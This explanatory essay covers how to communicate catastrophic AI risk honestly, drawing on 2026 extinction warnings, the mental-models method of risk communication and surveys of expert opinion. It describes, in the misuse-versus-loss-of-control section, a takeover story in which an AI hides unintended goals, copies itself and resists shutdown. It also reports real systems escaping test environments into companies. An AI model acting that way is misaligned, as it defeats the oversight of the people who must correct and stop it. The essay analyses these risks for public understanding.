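# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to the public without manipulating or misleading them

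## What makes catastrophic AI risk hard to explain honestly?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, up to human extinction. Some AI researchers, officials and campaigners think the chance is high enough that the public should hear about it. Others in the same fields think it is remote, or think that discussing it draws attention away from harms already under way. Risk communication, the exchange of information meant to help people decide well about a possible harm, developed around hazards such as radiation, industrial chemicals and disease. Its practitioners could usually point to people the hazard had already hurt. One difficulty in explaining catastrophic AI risk is that there are no such people to point to.

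The warning that AI could kill everyone reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years in research there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that outdoes people at practically every intellectual task. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views.

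Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online reported. The two statements belong together, but Forlini's article, for example, included the 10% estimate and omitted his view that the risk from existing models is low.

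Reactions to the warning split quickly. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) lists senior scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI who backed it and a Pentagon official who dismissed it as a "doom loop". Some critics called it hype. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that a machine able to destroy humanity is also worth enormous investment, though he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote.

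On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

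Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers kept the text to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about remedies, could all sign it. He said a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". As a result, readers learn from the sentence that many eminent people are worried, but not how extinction would come about, how likely those people think it is or what anyone should do.

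### Misuse and loss of control

"AI could kill all humans" can refer to two chains of events that differ in who wants the harm, and so in what would prevent it.

In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and the AI system helps as asked. Suppose someone without the training sets out to start a pandemic. A capable model explains which pathogen to choose, how to alter it and what went wrong in the last failed experiment, and the person gets further than they could have alone. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) gives a disease that kills most of the world's population as an example of the misuse people fear. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that people try, but it doesn't show how close they came. Most remedies for misuse limit access by controlling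 who may use a model, which requests it refuses and who can buy the laboratory materials.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. Seymour describes the usual story in order to reject it. In that story, a system picks up a goal during training that its makers did not intend. Since they would remove the goal if they noticed it, the system has a reason to hide it. Later, with more ability and access, it copies itself to other computers, gathers resources and resists being switched off, and by then nobody can stop it. Nobody in this story has to want harm, so remedies have to work even when everyone using the system means well. These include better training methods, ways to detect concealment, and limits on what a system can reach.

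Events in mid-2026 lent some support to the second story. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that their models had acted on their own, Veiga reported, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI systems from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked. These systems went outside their instructions, but they did not meet the definition, which requires a permanent loss of the ability to stop them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, judged that the systems of its day could not cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

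### Four difficulties

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Airline safety figures come from records of flights flown and aircraft lost, whereas Hubinger's 10% is one informed person's degree of belief. Another informed person can give a very different number without having made a mistake in arithmetic. Hinton, who has offered an estimate himself, told CNN that anyone who does so "is really just making a wild guess". Inside a laboratory a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), whereas outsiders hear it much as they would hear it from Boeing's head of safety before take-off. Researchers also use "p(doom)", the probability of doom, to refer to different events. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

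Without a record of past AI catastrophes, the case for worry has to rest on an argument that goes step by step from today's systems to later ones, and a listener may reasonably doubt any step. Speakers often leave the steps out. Roose noticed in 2023 that researchers sometimes did not explain how AI would cause society-wide disruption, and in 2026 GDN Online made the same observation about Hubinger's post. The listener can then judge only the speaker's standing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had relied on that standing, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best and hardly asking where the claims came from.

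Experts also disagree, and not only about the probability of catastrophe, which they put anywhere from well below that of nuclear war to near certainty. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. In such an agent, an ordinary program prompts a model for the next step, carries it out and repeats. Newport nevertheless thinks that these agents can do very great harm if companies give them hacking tools, remove their restraints and leave them running for days without supervision. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, so stories about its hidden aims mistake a description for a cause. Marks worries that developers can nudge their systems towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably fixes it.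 These three people could agree on almost every fact about the summer's incidents. Saying only that "experts disagree" is accurate but nearly useless, because it does not tell the listener which step of the argument is in dispute.

Another difficulty is that people who speak about AI risk often have a stake in the debate. Coxon told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but was troubled by where the pressure to race would lead. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,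 2026). Hendrycks has an interest too, since his center campaigns on AI risk and led a statement against Anthropic's conduct on the eve of the sale. So do some sceptics, such as LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs.

Knowing that someone has a stake in AI does not show how it influences what they say about the risk. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the September talk could be "PR and marketing", but said almost immediately that she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. An honest account can disclose a speaker's stake, but it still has to address the speaker's argument.

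The last difficulty is that an individual can do little alone. A smoker can stop smoking and a householder can fit a smoke alarm, but no comparable step protects a family from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. When Coxon's post spread, a friend who covers arts and culture asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini found no answer in the post. Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and he appealed mainly to fellow researchers. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz thought that such generalities would feed anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". Forlini was less critical and valued the post for making it easier for other insiders to speak.

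### The decisions people face

A warning that leads to no decision only leaves people worried, so it helps to ask what choices the public has. The responses to Coxon contained at least four such choices.

People who want to influence AI policy can both vote and write to their representatives. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and people on social media urged others to call their legislators. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* carried the headline that the American midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation, which is an advocate's reading of the result. A voter needs to know what a proposed law would do, whether it addresses misuse or loss of control, what it would cost and where the candidates stand. A precise probability matters less, because someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% might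 both support outside inspection of AI companies. They are more likely to disagree about a ban, because a ban would cost a great deal if the fear is misplaced.

Fewer people face a choice of career, but information about the risk matters more to that decision. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon left the industry and asked laboratory staff to consider whether to put their heads down "or take this moment to call for different conditions". Marks believes much the same about the danger but stays at Anthropic, hoping that his safety research will reduce it. A student deciding whether to apply there would learn more from their disagreement than from another estimate of the risk.

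People decide every day whether to use AI products, and they can easily misunderstand how that choice affects catastrophic risk. The AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, which Newport thought "a good start". Asking a chatbot for a recipe does not expose the user to catastrophic AI risk the way eating spoiled meat exposes the eater to food poisoning. A boycott could only work indirectly, by costing the companies money or showing politicians that people care. Anyone who recommends one should explain this, or readers may stop using the chatbot and feel safer for no reason.

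### Informing, advocating and misleading

Informing people means giving them what they need to reach their own conclusion, including facts that weaken the speaker's case. Advocacy means arguing openly for a conclusion or a policy. Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. Coxon's appeal to laboratory staff was plainly advocacy. A campaigner who printed Hubinger's "1 in 10" on a leaflet beside a picture of an airliner, knowing that readers would take it for a crash rate, would be manipulating them, even though the number was copied correctly. Philosophers dispute exactly where to draw the line, but clear cases like these are enough to start from.

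People can also mislead without intending to, by exaggerating or understating the risk. Speakers exaggerate it when they present a guess as a measurement, or a fear about future systems as a fact about present ones. Newport's title is an example, even though Newport doubts the extinction claim. It suggests that Hubinger and Marks had threatened people, when they had reported what they were afraid of.

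Reassurance can go beyond the evidence as easily as alarm can. Even if warnings help AI companies sell shares, the companies' motives don't show that their systems are safe. Quoting the International AI Safety Report's judgement on existing systems as though it covered future ones is a similar mistake. Silence can reassure people too. Coxon alleged that many executives soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Hendrycks told Roose in 2023 that some industry leaders had until then voiced their concerns only privately. If they are right, the public for years heard less concern than these leaders felt.

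We may never learn from events who was wrong. If the true chance of extinction by 2036 were 12%, there would be an 88% chance that it didn't happen by then, and Hubinger's estimate would still have been fair. But people who remembered only that Anthropic's staff predicted the end of the world would reasonably conclude that the warning had been false.

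## How does the mental-models method find out what people need to be told?

A reader who takes Hubinger's 10% for something like an airline's crash rate is interpreting it through an idea they already had, and whoever published the figure will probably never find out. People misunderstand warnings about chemicals, diseases and floods in the same way. In the early 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for identifying these existing ideas before anyone writes a leaflet. The group calls them mental models, meaning people's working ideas of how a hazard arises, what it does and what can be done about it. M. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote the method's handbook, *Risk Communication*, with Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman. They asked readers to treat it as a field guide "rather than a cookbook".

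The group's first subject was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses and can cause lung cancer. An agency that wanted a leaflet on it would normally ask a radiation physicist what people should know, then pass the answer to a public relations firm. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, points out that nobody in this procedure finds out what householders already believe or works out what they have to decide.

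The mental-models method has five steps. First, the team asks members of the audience about their choices and scientists about the facts that bear on those choices. Second, it draws those facts as a diagram, called the expert model. Third, it holds open-ended interviews with members of the audience. Fourth, it compares their beliefs with the diagram and uses a questionnaire to measure how common each belief is. Finally, it drafts a message, tests it on people from the audience and revises it, several times if necessary.

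### Drawing the expert model

The radon diagram should contain what a householder needs to know to decide whether to test the house, whether to pay for repairs if the reading is high, and what to tell a buyer. A physicist choosing the content might begin with the structure of the atom, which helps with none of these decisions.

The diagram is an influence diagram, a set of factors (nodes) joined by arrows. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay by Fischhoff and Kara Morgan, gives the example of an arrow from a patient's age to severe COVID-19. In a radon diagram, arrows run from the uranium in the soil, the openings in the foundations and the ventilation to the concentration of radon indoors. That concentration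 and smoking each have an arrow to lung cancer. Repairs are also a node, with an arrow to the openings.

Each factor has a probability that depends on the factors with arrows pointing to it. The indoor concentration *C*, for example, has the probability P(*C* | soil, openings, ventilation). A missing arrow means that one factor does not directly affect another. No arrow runs from soil to cancer, because soil affects cancer risk only through the air that people breathe. A team can draw the diagram without filling in the numbers, and for a leaflet the structure may be enough.

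No single specialist knows enough to draw the whole diagram. A diagram for radon requires specialists in soil, buildings and lungs, so drawing it also shows the team which expertise it lacks. This is easiest when specialists agree about the arrows, as they largely do for radon but not for AI.

According to *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), the team needs a nearly finished diagram before it designs the interviews, because the diagram guides which topics to cover. The drawback is that interviewers arrive with a detailed picture of the right answer and have to avoid revealing it.

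### Interviewing without giving the answers away

The interviewer tries to get people to talk as much as possible while imposing as few outside ideas and terms as possible. Bostrom (1997), in *Vaccine Risk Communication*, gives the opening request as "Tell me what you know about" the subject "and any risks it poses", after which the interviewer mostly listens.

Even a polite clarification from the interviewer can distort the evidence of what people believe. In one interview on climate change that Morgan reproduces, the interviewee asked whether the interviewer meant global warming. The interviewer replied only "Climate change." Without further guidance, the interviewee said that the earth was warming because there were holes in the atmosphere, confusing climate change with damage to the ozone layer. Another interviewee blamed cars and aerosol cans and suspected the space shuttle, because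 it flies up through the atmosphere. Few people designing a questionnaire would have thought to ask about the shuttle.

When the person slows down, the interviewer returns to something he or she has already mentioned, typically by saying something like "You said that radon comes in through the basement" and asking to hear more. This is harder than it sounds. Morgan's group first sent engineering students with tape recorders to interview their friends, but within minutes most of the friends had realised that the student knew a lot about radon and were asking the questions themselves. The group then hired a public health nurse and trained the nurse in what Morgan calls "Eliza-like" technique, after a 1960s computer program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements back into questions.

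Interviewees still ask for information, and in one of the *Sample transcripts of mental model interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), the interviewer puts off answering. If an interviewee reveals a dangerous misunderstanding, the interviewer should give them the facts before leaving, but only after the team has recorded what the interviewee thought.

Once the person has nothing to add, the interviewer raises topics from the expert model. The topics Bostrom lists are how people come into contact with the hazard, how it affects them, how people assess and control it, how it compares with other risks, and the interviewee's own risk. These prompts should name topics without giving facts. For example, an interviewer who asks "How would you get radon out of a house?" reveals that radon can be removed, so it is better to ask what happens over time in a house with radon.

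Some studies end the interview with set tasks, such as sorting photographs, defining terms or making a hypothetical decision. By then the interviewee has picked up ideas from the interviewer, so an idea that first comes up during these tasks is weaker evidence of what they thought beforehand.

Morgan reports that new ideas become rare after about 20 interviews with a well-defined audience, and simple probability suggests why. If a share *p* of the audience holds a belief, and every interviewee who holds it mentions it, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 interviews, the chance is 88% for a belief that one person in ten holds, but only 46% for a belief that three people in a hundred hold. The true chances are lower because real interviewees forget things.

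Twenty interviews are too few to show how common a belief is. If 7 of the 20 people expressed it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. In an early interview about power lines, one person said that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the wires and leaks off onto people. Morgan's group thought it had a serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anyone else believed this.

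### Scoring an interview

The team analyses a transcript by breaking it into statements and matching each to a part of the expert model. The example below is invented, and its diagram is cut down to ten ideas.

| What the householder said | Matching idea in the expert model | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| It's a gas that comes up out of the ground | Radon travels through soil | Yes |
| It gets in through the basement | Radon enters by openings in the foundations | Yes |
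| It's mostly from mining waste | None | No |
| It gives you lung cancer | Breathing radon can cause lung cancer | Yes |
| You can buy a kit to check for it | A test can measure it | Yes |
| Once it's in the walls you're stuck with it | None | No |

The householder never mentioned the other six ideas: ordinary soil and rock give off radon, fresh air dilutes it, its decay products lodge in the lungs, smoking adds to the danger, the radon soon disappears once no more gets in, and repairs can keep it out. So the householder covered 4 of the 10 expert ideas (40%), and 4 of the householder's 6 statements were right (67%). The team needs both figures because somebody who said only that radon is a gas from the ground would score 100% for accuracy but 10% for coverage.

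Neither figure shows which mistakes matter. Both of this householder's errors affect the decision to test for radon. People who blame mining waste and live nowhere near a mine see no need to test, and people who think the gas has ruined the house for good think testing is pointless. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, a 1997 law journal article, describes interviewees who did attribute radon mainly to industrial or mining waste.

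A statement that matches nothing on the diagram may be a mistake or something the experts missed. A study in Kenya looked at why farmers rejected a chemical dip for poultry carcasses that could reduce foodborne illness. According to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, the experts had not known that consumers refused disinfected meat because they feared the disinfectant. In such cases, the team adds the factor to the expert model and, if necessary, brings in a scientist to assess it.

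### From beliefs to a tested leaflet

Once the team has a list of beliefs, it writes a questionnaire and gives it to a larger sample. Good questions are hard to write. When Morgan's group studied the fields around power lines, it struggled to find everyday wording precise enough for every physicist to give the same answer. Some of the group's questionnaires offered five answers ("true", "maybe true", "don't know", "maybe false" and "false"), which helps distinguish firm mistakes from guesses.

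The questionnaires showed that about a third of Americans held the mistaken belief about radon that mattered most, that it contaminates a house permanently and nothing can be done. They had reasoned sensibly from what they knew about long-lasting radioactive waste and land poisoned for years by pesticides, but nobody had told them that radon's decay products are very short-lived.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not know about this belief when it mailed out hundreds of thousands of copies of its first citizen's guide to radon, which advised people to measure the radon in their homes. People who believed that the damage was permanent would have had no remedy for a high reading, and would have faced a moral dilemma whenever they wanted to sell the house. Morgan argues that they may have rationally decided not to measure. More vivid warnings about cancer would not have helped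 them, and might even have given them more reason not to want to know. They needed to hear that a contractor could fix the problem. Morgan says that the agency knew about the belief by the time of its much-improved second edition, because his group had briefed it at length.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) point out in *Development and Evaluation of Communications* that interviews and questionnaires usually reveal many more gaps and mistakes than a short leaflet can address. The team therefore selects facts that many people don't know and that could change what they decide. Leaving facts out can do harm, however. Bostrom warns in *Risk Perceptions* that people who learn how severe a risk is, but not how to control it, may worry to no purpose.

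The next step is the think-aloud test, in which people from the audience read a draft and say whatever comes into their minds. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff call it the simplest test of a draft. A reader may stumble over a word, look for something that isn't there, misunderstand a sentence, or find the tone wrong. Someone reading a draft radon leaflet might ask why they should buy a test kit, a question an expert reviewer would be unlikely to raise.

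Morgan's group revised its climate brochure extensively after colleagues checked it, and again after outside experts did. Lay readers then went through it line by line, which led to more major revisions. A group of blue-collar readers said they got lost in the dense text, so the team added a two-page overview. Morgan writes that every evaluation turned up important problems.

Even experienced communicators need to test their messages. The Chemical Manufacturers Association once asked three leading specialists to write a manual on comparing risks, which included 14 sample passages, good and bad, for the manager of a chemical plant. When a Carnegie Mellon team had several groups of Americans rate the passages, the ratings did not correlate with the specialists' predictions.

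### What happened when people read the radon leaflets

The group wrote two radon leaflets and evaluated them in two papers in 1994. One of these, *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues), examined the texts without involving readers. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of the method's applications, reports that the leaflets covered no more of the relevant content than seven other brochures but were better organised than all of them.

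Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, compared the two leaflets with the EPA's. They randomly assigned undergraduates to read a leaflet or do an unrelated filler task. The tests included 58 true-or-false statements, covering both expert ideas and common mistakes, and seven multiple-choice questions on topics such as health effects, detection and repair. Participants also recalled what they had read, solved problems and thought aloud. Readers of the group's leaflets did better on knowledge and commented more favourably. The review gives the direction of these results but not their size.

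Random assignment makes this good evidence that the leaflets taught those students more, but the study is weaker evidence about householders. The students were a convenience sample, few of them would have had a house to test, and the people who designed the leaflets also wrote the questions. The study measured knowledge, so it can't show whether anyone later bought a test kit.

### Why the authors don't blame public ignorance

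Scientists who feel ignored often fall back on the deficit model, the view that people reject expert advice because they lack knowledge or reason badly, and that more facts will persuade them. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff argue that scientists who hold this view can enjoy being the clever ones without having to find out what people need. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) criticizes communicators who ask experts what to say, have a committee approve it, and conclude when the message fails that the audience was stupid or hysterical. According to the book, the public then gets less information and less respect the next time.

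An EPA exercise shows how easily an agency can misjudge what people need to be told. The agency ranked environmental problems itself and commissioned a poll that gave people a long list of alarming hazards to rate. The public put hazardous waste sites far higher than the agency did, and Frederick W. Allen of the EPA wrote that "the general public simply does not have the information". Morgan and others later asked people to name risks to health, safety and the environment without giving them a list. More of them named ordinary pollutants (21%) than exotic ones (13%). The surveys show that a ranking can depend heavily on how the researcher asks, but they don't prove that the list created the fear, because they took place a few years apart and asked different questions.

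People who know the facts may still judge a hazard differently from experts because they care about other things. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* reviews studies in which people's ratings of a hazard depended on expected deaths, but also on whether it was voluntary and controllable, and whether it could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. Teaching people about probability would not remove those concerns, and it isn't obvious that it should. Knowing more facts doesn't reliably produce agreement either. Johnson's review, *Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, found that in about half of the studies of nuclear power, people who knew more technical facts were more supportive. In the rest, knowledge made no difference or opponents knew more.

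This doesn't mean that the public is well informed. A third of Americans were wrong about radon, and the method depends on finding such errors. But the researchers reject the assumption that an error is the listener's fault and that any additional fact will correct it.

### Criticisms and replies

The method scores lay people on how much of the expert model they can reproduce, but never scores experts on the lay model. Bostrom's own work shows why this may give experts too much authority. Experts disagree about how to combine the probability of harm with its severity, and about whether to count harms other than cancer. Life scientists rate nuclear power as riskier than other scientists do. So a diagram of the expert model can contain value judgements that look like facts.

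It can also be hard to tell a misconception from a disagreement. Some people told interviewers that they could feel the electric field when they walked beneath a power line. Very strong fields do cause sensations, but people rarely encounter them in daily life, and Bostrom concludes that the claim is "probably a misconception". That seems reasonable, but it is the expert's judgement. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities support, had a stake in the subject and paid for part of the group's research, though this doesn't show that the judgement was biased.

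Interviews can also correct the experts when they have overlooked something, as happened in Kenya, but they do not settle a dispute about which harms count. A team can reduce this problem by scoring only the statements that qualified people agree on and recording the rest as disagreements, though on AI that might leave much of an interview unscored.

A more practical objection is that the method is expensive. After twenty interviews, a team still has to code long transcripts, run a survey, draft the message and test it several times. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff accept that most scientists lack the skills to use the method well, and they want institutions to employ specialists. Such teams don't always last. The US Food and Drug Administration began building one in 2003 but later disbanded the support staff, and as of 2023 its advisory committee had not met since 2018. But mailing hundreds of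 thousands of copies of a leaflet that misses the point is also expensive. A team with little money could still run think-aloud tests, which need only a draft and some willing readers.

Nobody knows whether a cheaper procedure would work nearly as well. The review's literature search, done in February 2014, found more than 100 studies that applied the method, but researchers wrote and tested a communication in only 12 of them. Most of the rest stopped after the interviews or the survey. Five of the 12 assigned participants at random, and only four tested the message on its intended audience. Few of the comparison leaflets came with an account of how they were designed, so we can't tell from the trials whether the mental-models method works better than another method.

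All 12 studies reported some benefit, usually in knowledge. Unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished, though, and most researchers wrote their own knowledge tests. People who read a leaflet naturally do well on questions that its makers wrote about its contents. Members of the original group took part in seven of the studies, but their results were no more favourable than those of other teams.

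Only one of the 12 measured behaviour. Julie Downs and colleagues gave urban teenage girls in the United States an interactive video about sexually transmitted disease, developed using the method. Others received a book with the same content or a brochure. Over six months, girls in the comparison groups were twice as likely to be diagnosed with such a disease. Those who saw the video were also less likely to report having sex during the first three months, though not during the next three, and the groups did not differ in reported condom use. The video group did not learn significantly more than the others. The method is meant to work by correcting beliefs, so the video format may explain much of the benefit.

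Supporters of the method have a principled answer to the shortage of evidence on behaviour. Bostrom points out in her vaccine paper that a leaflet can correct a mistake without changing the decision, and that the decision may still be a better one. A householder who understands radon and decides that the money is better spent elsewhere has used the leaflet as intended. But if unchanged behaviour never counts against the method, its supporters need another test that it could fail. They could check whether people's choices become more consistent with their stated priorities, which none of the 12 trials did.

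For hazards that no individual can avoid, the review suggests measuring attitudes instead. Michael Maharik and Fischhoff did so in 1993 with a brochure on nuclear energy sources in space, the closest of the 12 subjects to catastrophic AI risk. Their participants came from a nature society. Those who read the brochure scored higher on a 66-item test than the comparison groups, but their attitudes to the technology did not differ significantly.

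## What can honestly be said when AI experts disagree?

Specialists dispute many of the causal arrows that an expert model of AI catastrophe would need. It is more honest to draw each arrow that serious people argue about, and to write beside it how much evidence there is for it, than to draw them all alike, which would present opinions as knowledge. Leaving out every disputed arrow would leave little to draw.

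### A sketch of the expert model

Eight factors cover most of the argument: the growth of AI capabilities, competition between developers, the goals a system acquires in training, safeguards, access by malicious users, detection of dangerous behaviour, government response, and the outcome, ranging from no serious harm to human extinction. In the table, "observed" means someone has documented the link in existing systems or companies, "argued" means the link rests on reasoning and partial evidence, and "disputed" means informed people reject it.

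| Link | What it claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Competition → capability growth | Developers who fear falling behind build stronger systems sooner | Observed |
| Competition → safeguards | The same fear leads developers to cut testing and protection | Argued |
| Capability growth → more capability growth | AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Disputed |
| Capability growth → goals acquired in training | Stronger systems develop aims of their own, such as staying switched on | Disputed |
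| Goals acquired in training → detection | A system with unwanted aims hides them | Argued |
| Access by malicious users → outcome | People use AI to cause mass death | Attempts observed, success argued |
| Safeguards → outcome | Refusals, access limits and supervision prevent harm | Observed for some present harms, disputed for much stronger systems |
| Detection → government response | Warning signs lead governments to act in time | Disputed |
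| Government response → access | Governments restrict who may use a model | Observed |
| Goals acquired in training → outcome | A system with unwanted aims escapes control and very many people die | Disputed |

The evidence on competition comes from people who work at the competing companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories are advocating a policy, since they want the US government to help develop ways of slowing the whole field, but they are also describing their own workplaces. It is less clear that the pressure weakens safeguards, and even Coxon had not seen that happen at Anthropic.

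Researchers are divided over whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own development. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at six leading AI venues to judge the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

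There is evidence of attempts to misuse AI, and also of AI abilities that could be misused. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who signed the July statement, wrote that her group's tests show AI agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software. Causing mass death this way would take several more steps, which nobody has observed.

The detection link depends on whether people can find out why a system does what it does. In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for those systems' choices.

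According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. The institute runs a regular panel, called LEAP, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident. Experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed in 2026 feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

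An expert may be more confident in one step of an argument about AI risk than in another. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. If that happens, he added, "most people could die", as Axios reported. He expects the loss of control but says only that the deaths could follow, and both predictions depend on a condition that people might avoid. A headline saying that an OpenAI director expects AI to kill most people would omit these distinctions.

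### Tool or agent?

Much of the disagreement is about what shapes the goals that AI systems acquire in training and what those goals lead to. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with professional or graduate experience of AI to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

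The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AI that outperforms humans to arrive sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and gave more weight to safety research.

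Safety researchers and academics disagreed less about whether an advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives than about whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. On the first question, safety researchers' average rating was 3.71 and academics' was 3.35. On the second, the averages were 1.29 and 2.93. A leaflet that explained only why an AI might resist being switched off would leave out the point on which these groups differed most.

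At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The first statement had 43% agreement and the second had 77%, which add up to 120%.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. In Field's results, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the prediction that advanced systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name.

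Field suggests that safety communication should begin with these concepts. That may help, but the survey can't show that learning them makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Someone can also know an argument without knowing its name, or know both and find the argument weak. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the machine-learning terms, though the survey included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. The two clusters are useful for describing the positions people hold, but only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

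### Four wordings, four results

Personal estimates of the odds differ in their time limits and conditions. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neither figure is directly comparable to Hubinger's, which was for the next decade.

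A survey can put the same question to many people, but the wording of the question then matters a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the researchers they surveyed for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. For example, if five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 15.6%. Reporting both figures shows readers the typical answer without hiding the respondents who are much more worried.

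Other randomly chosen respondents received one of two variants. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the researchers asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
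| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, as one of five outcomes adding up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

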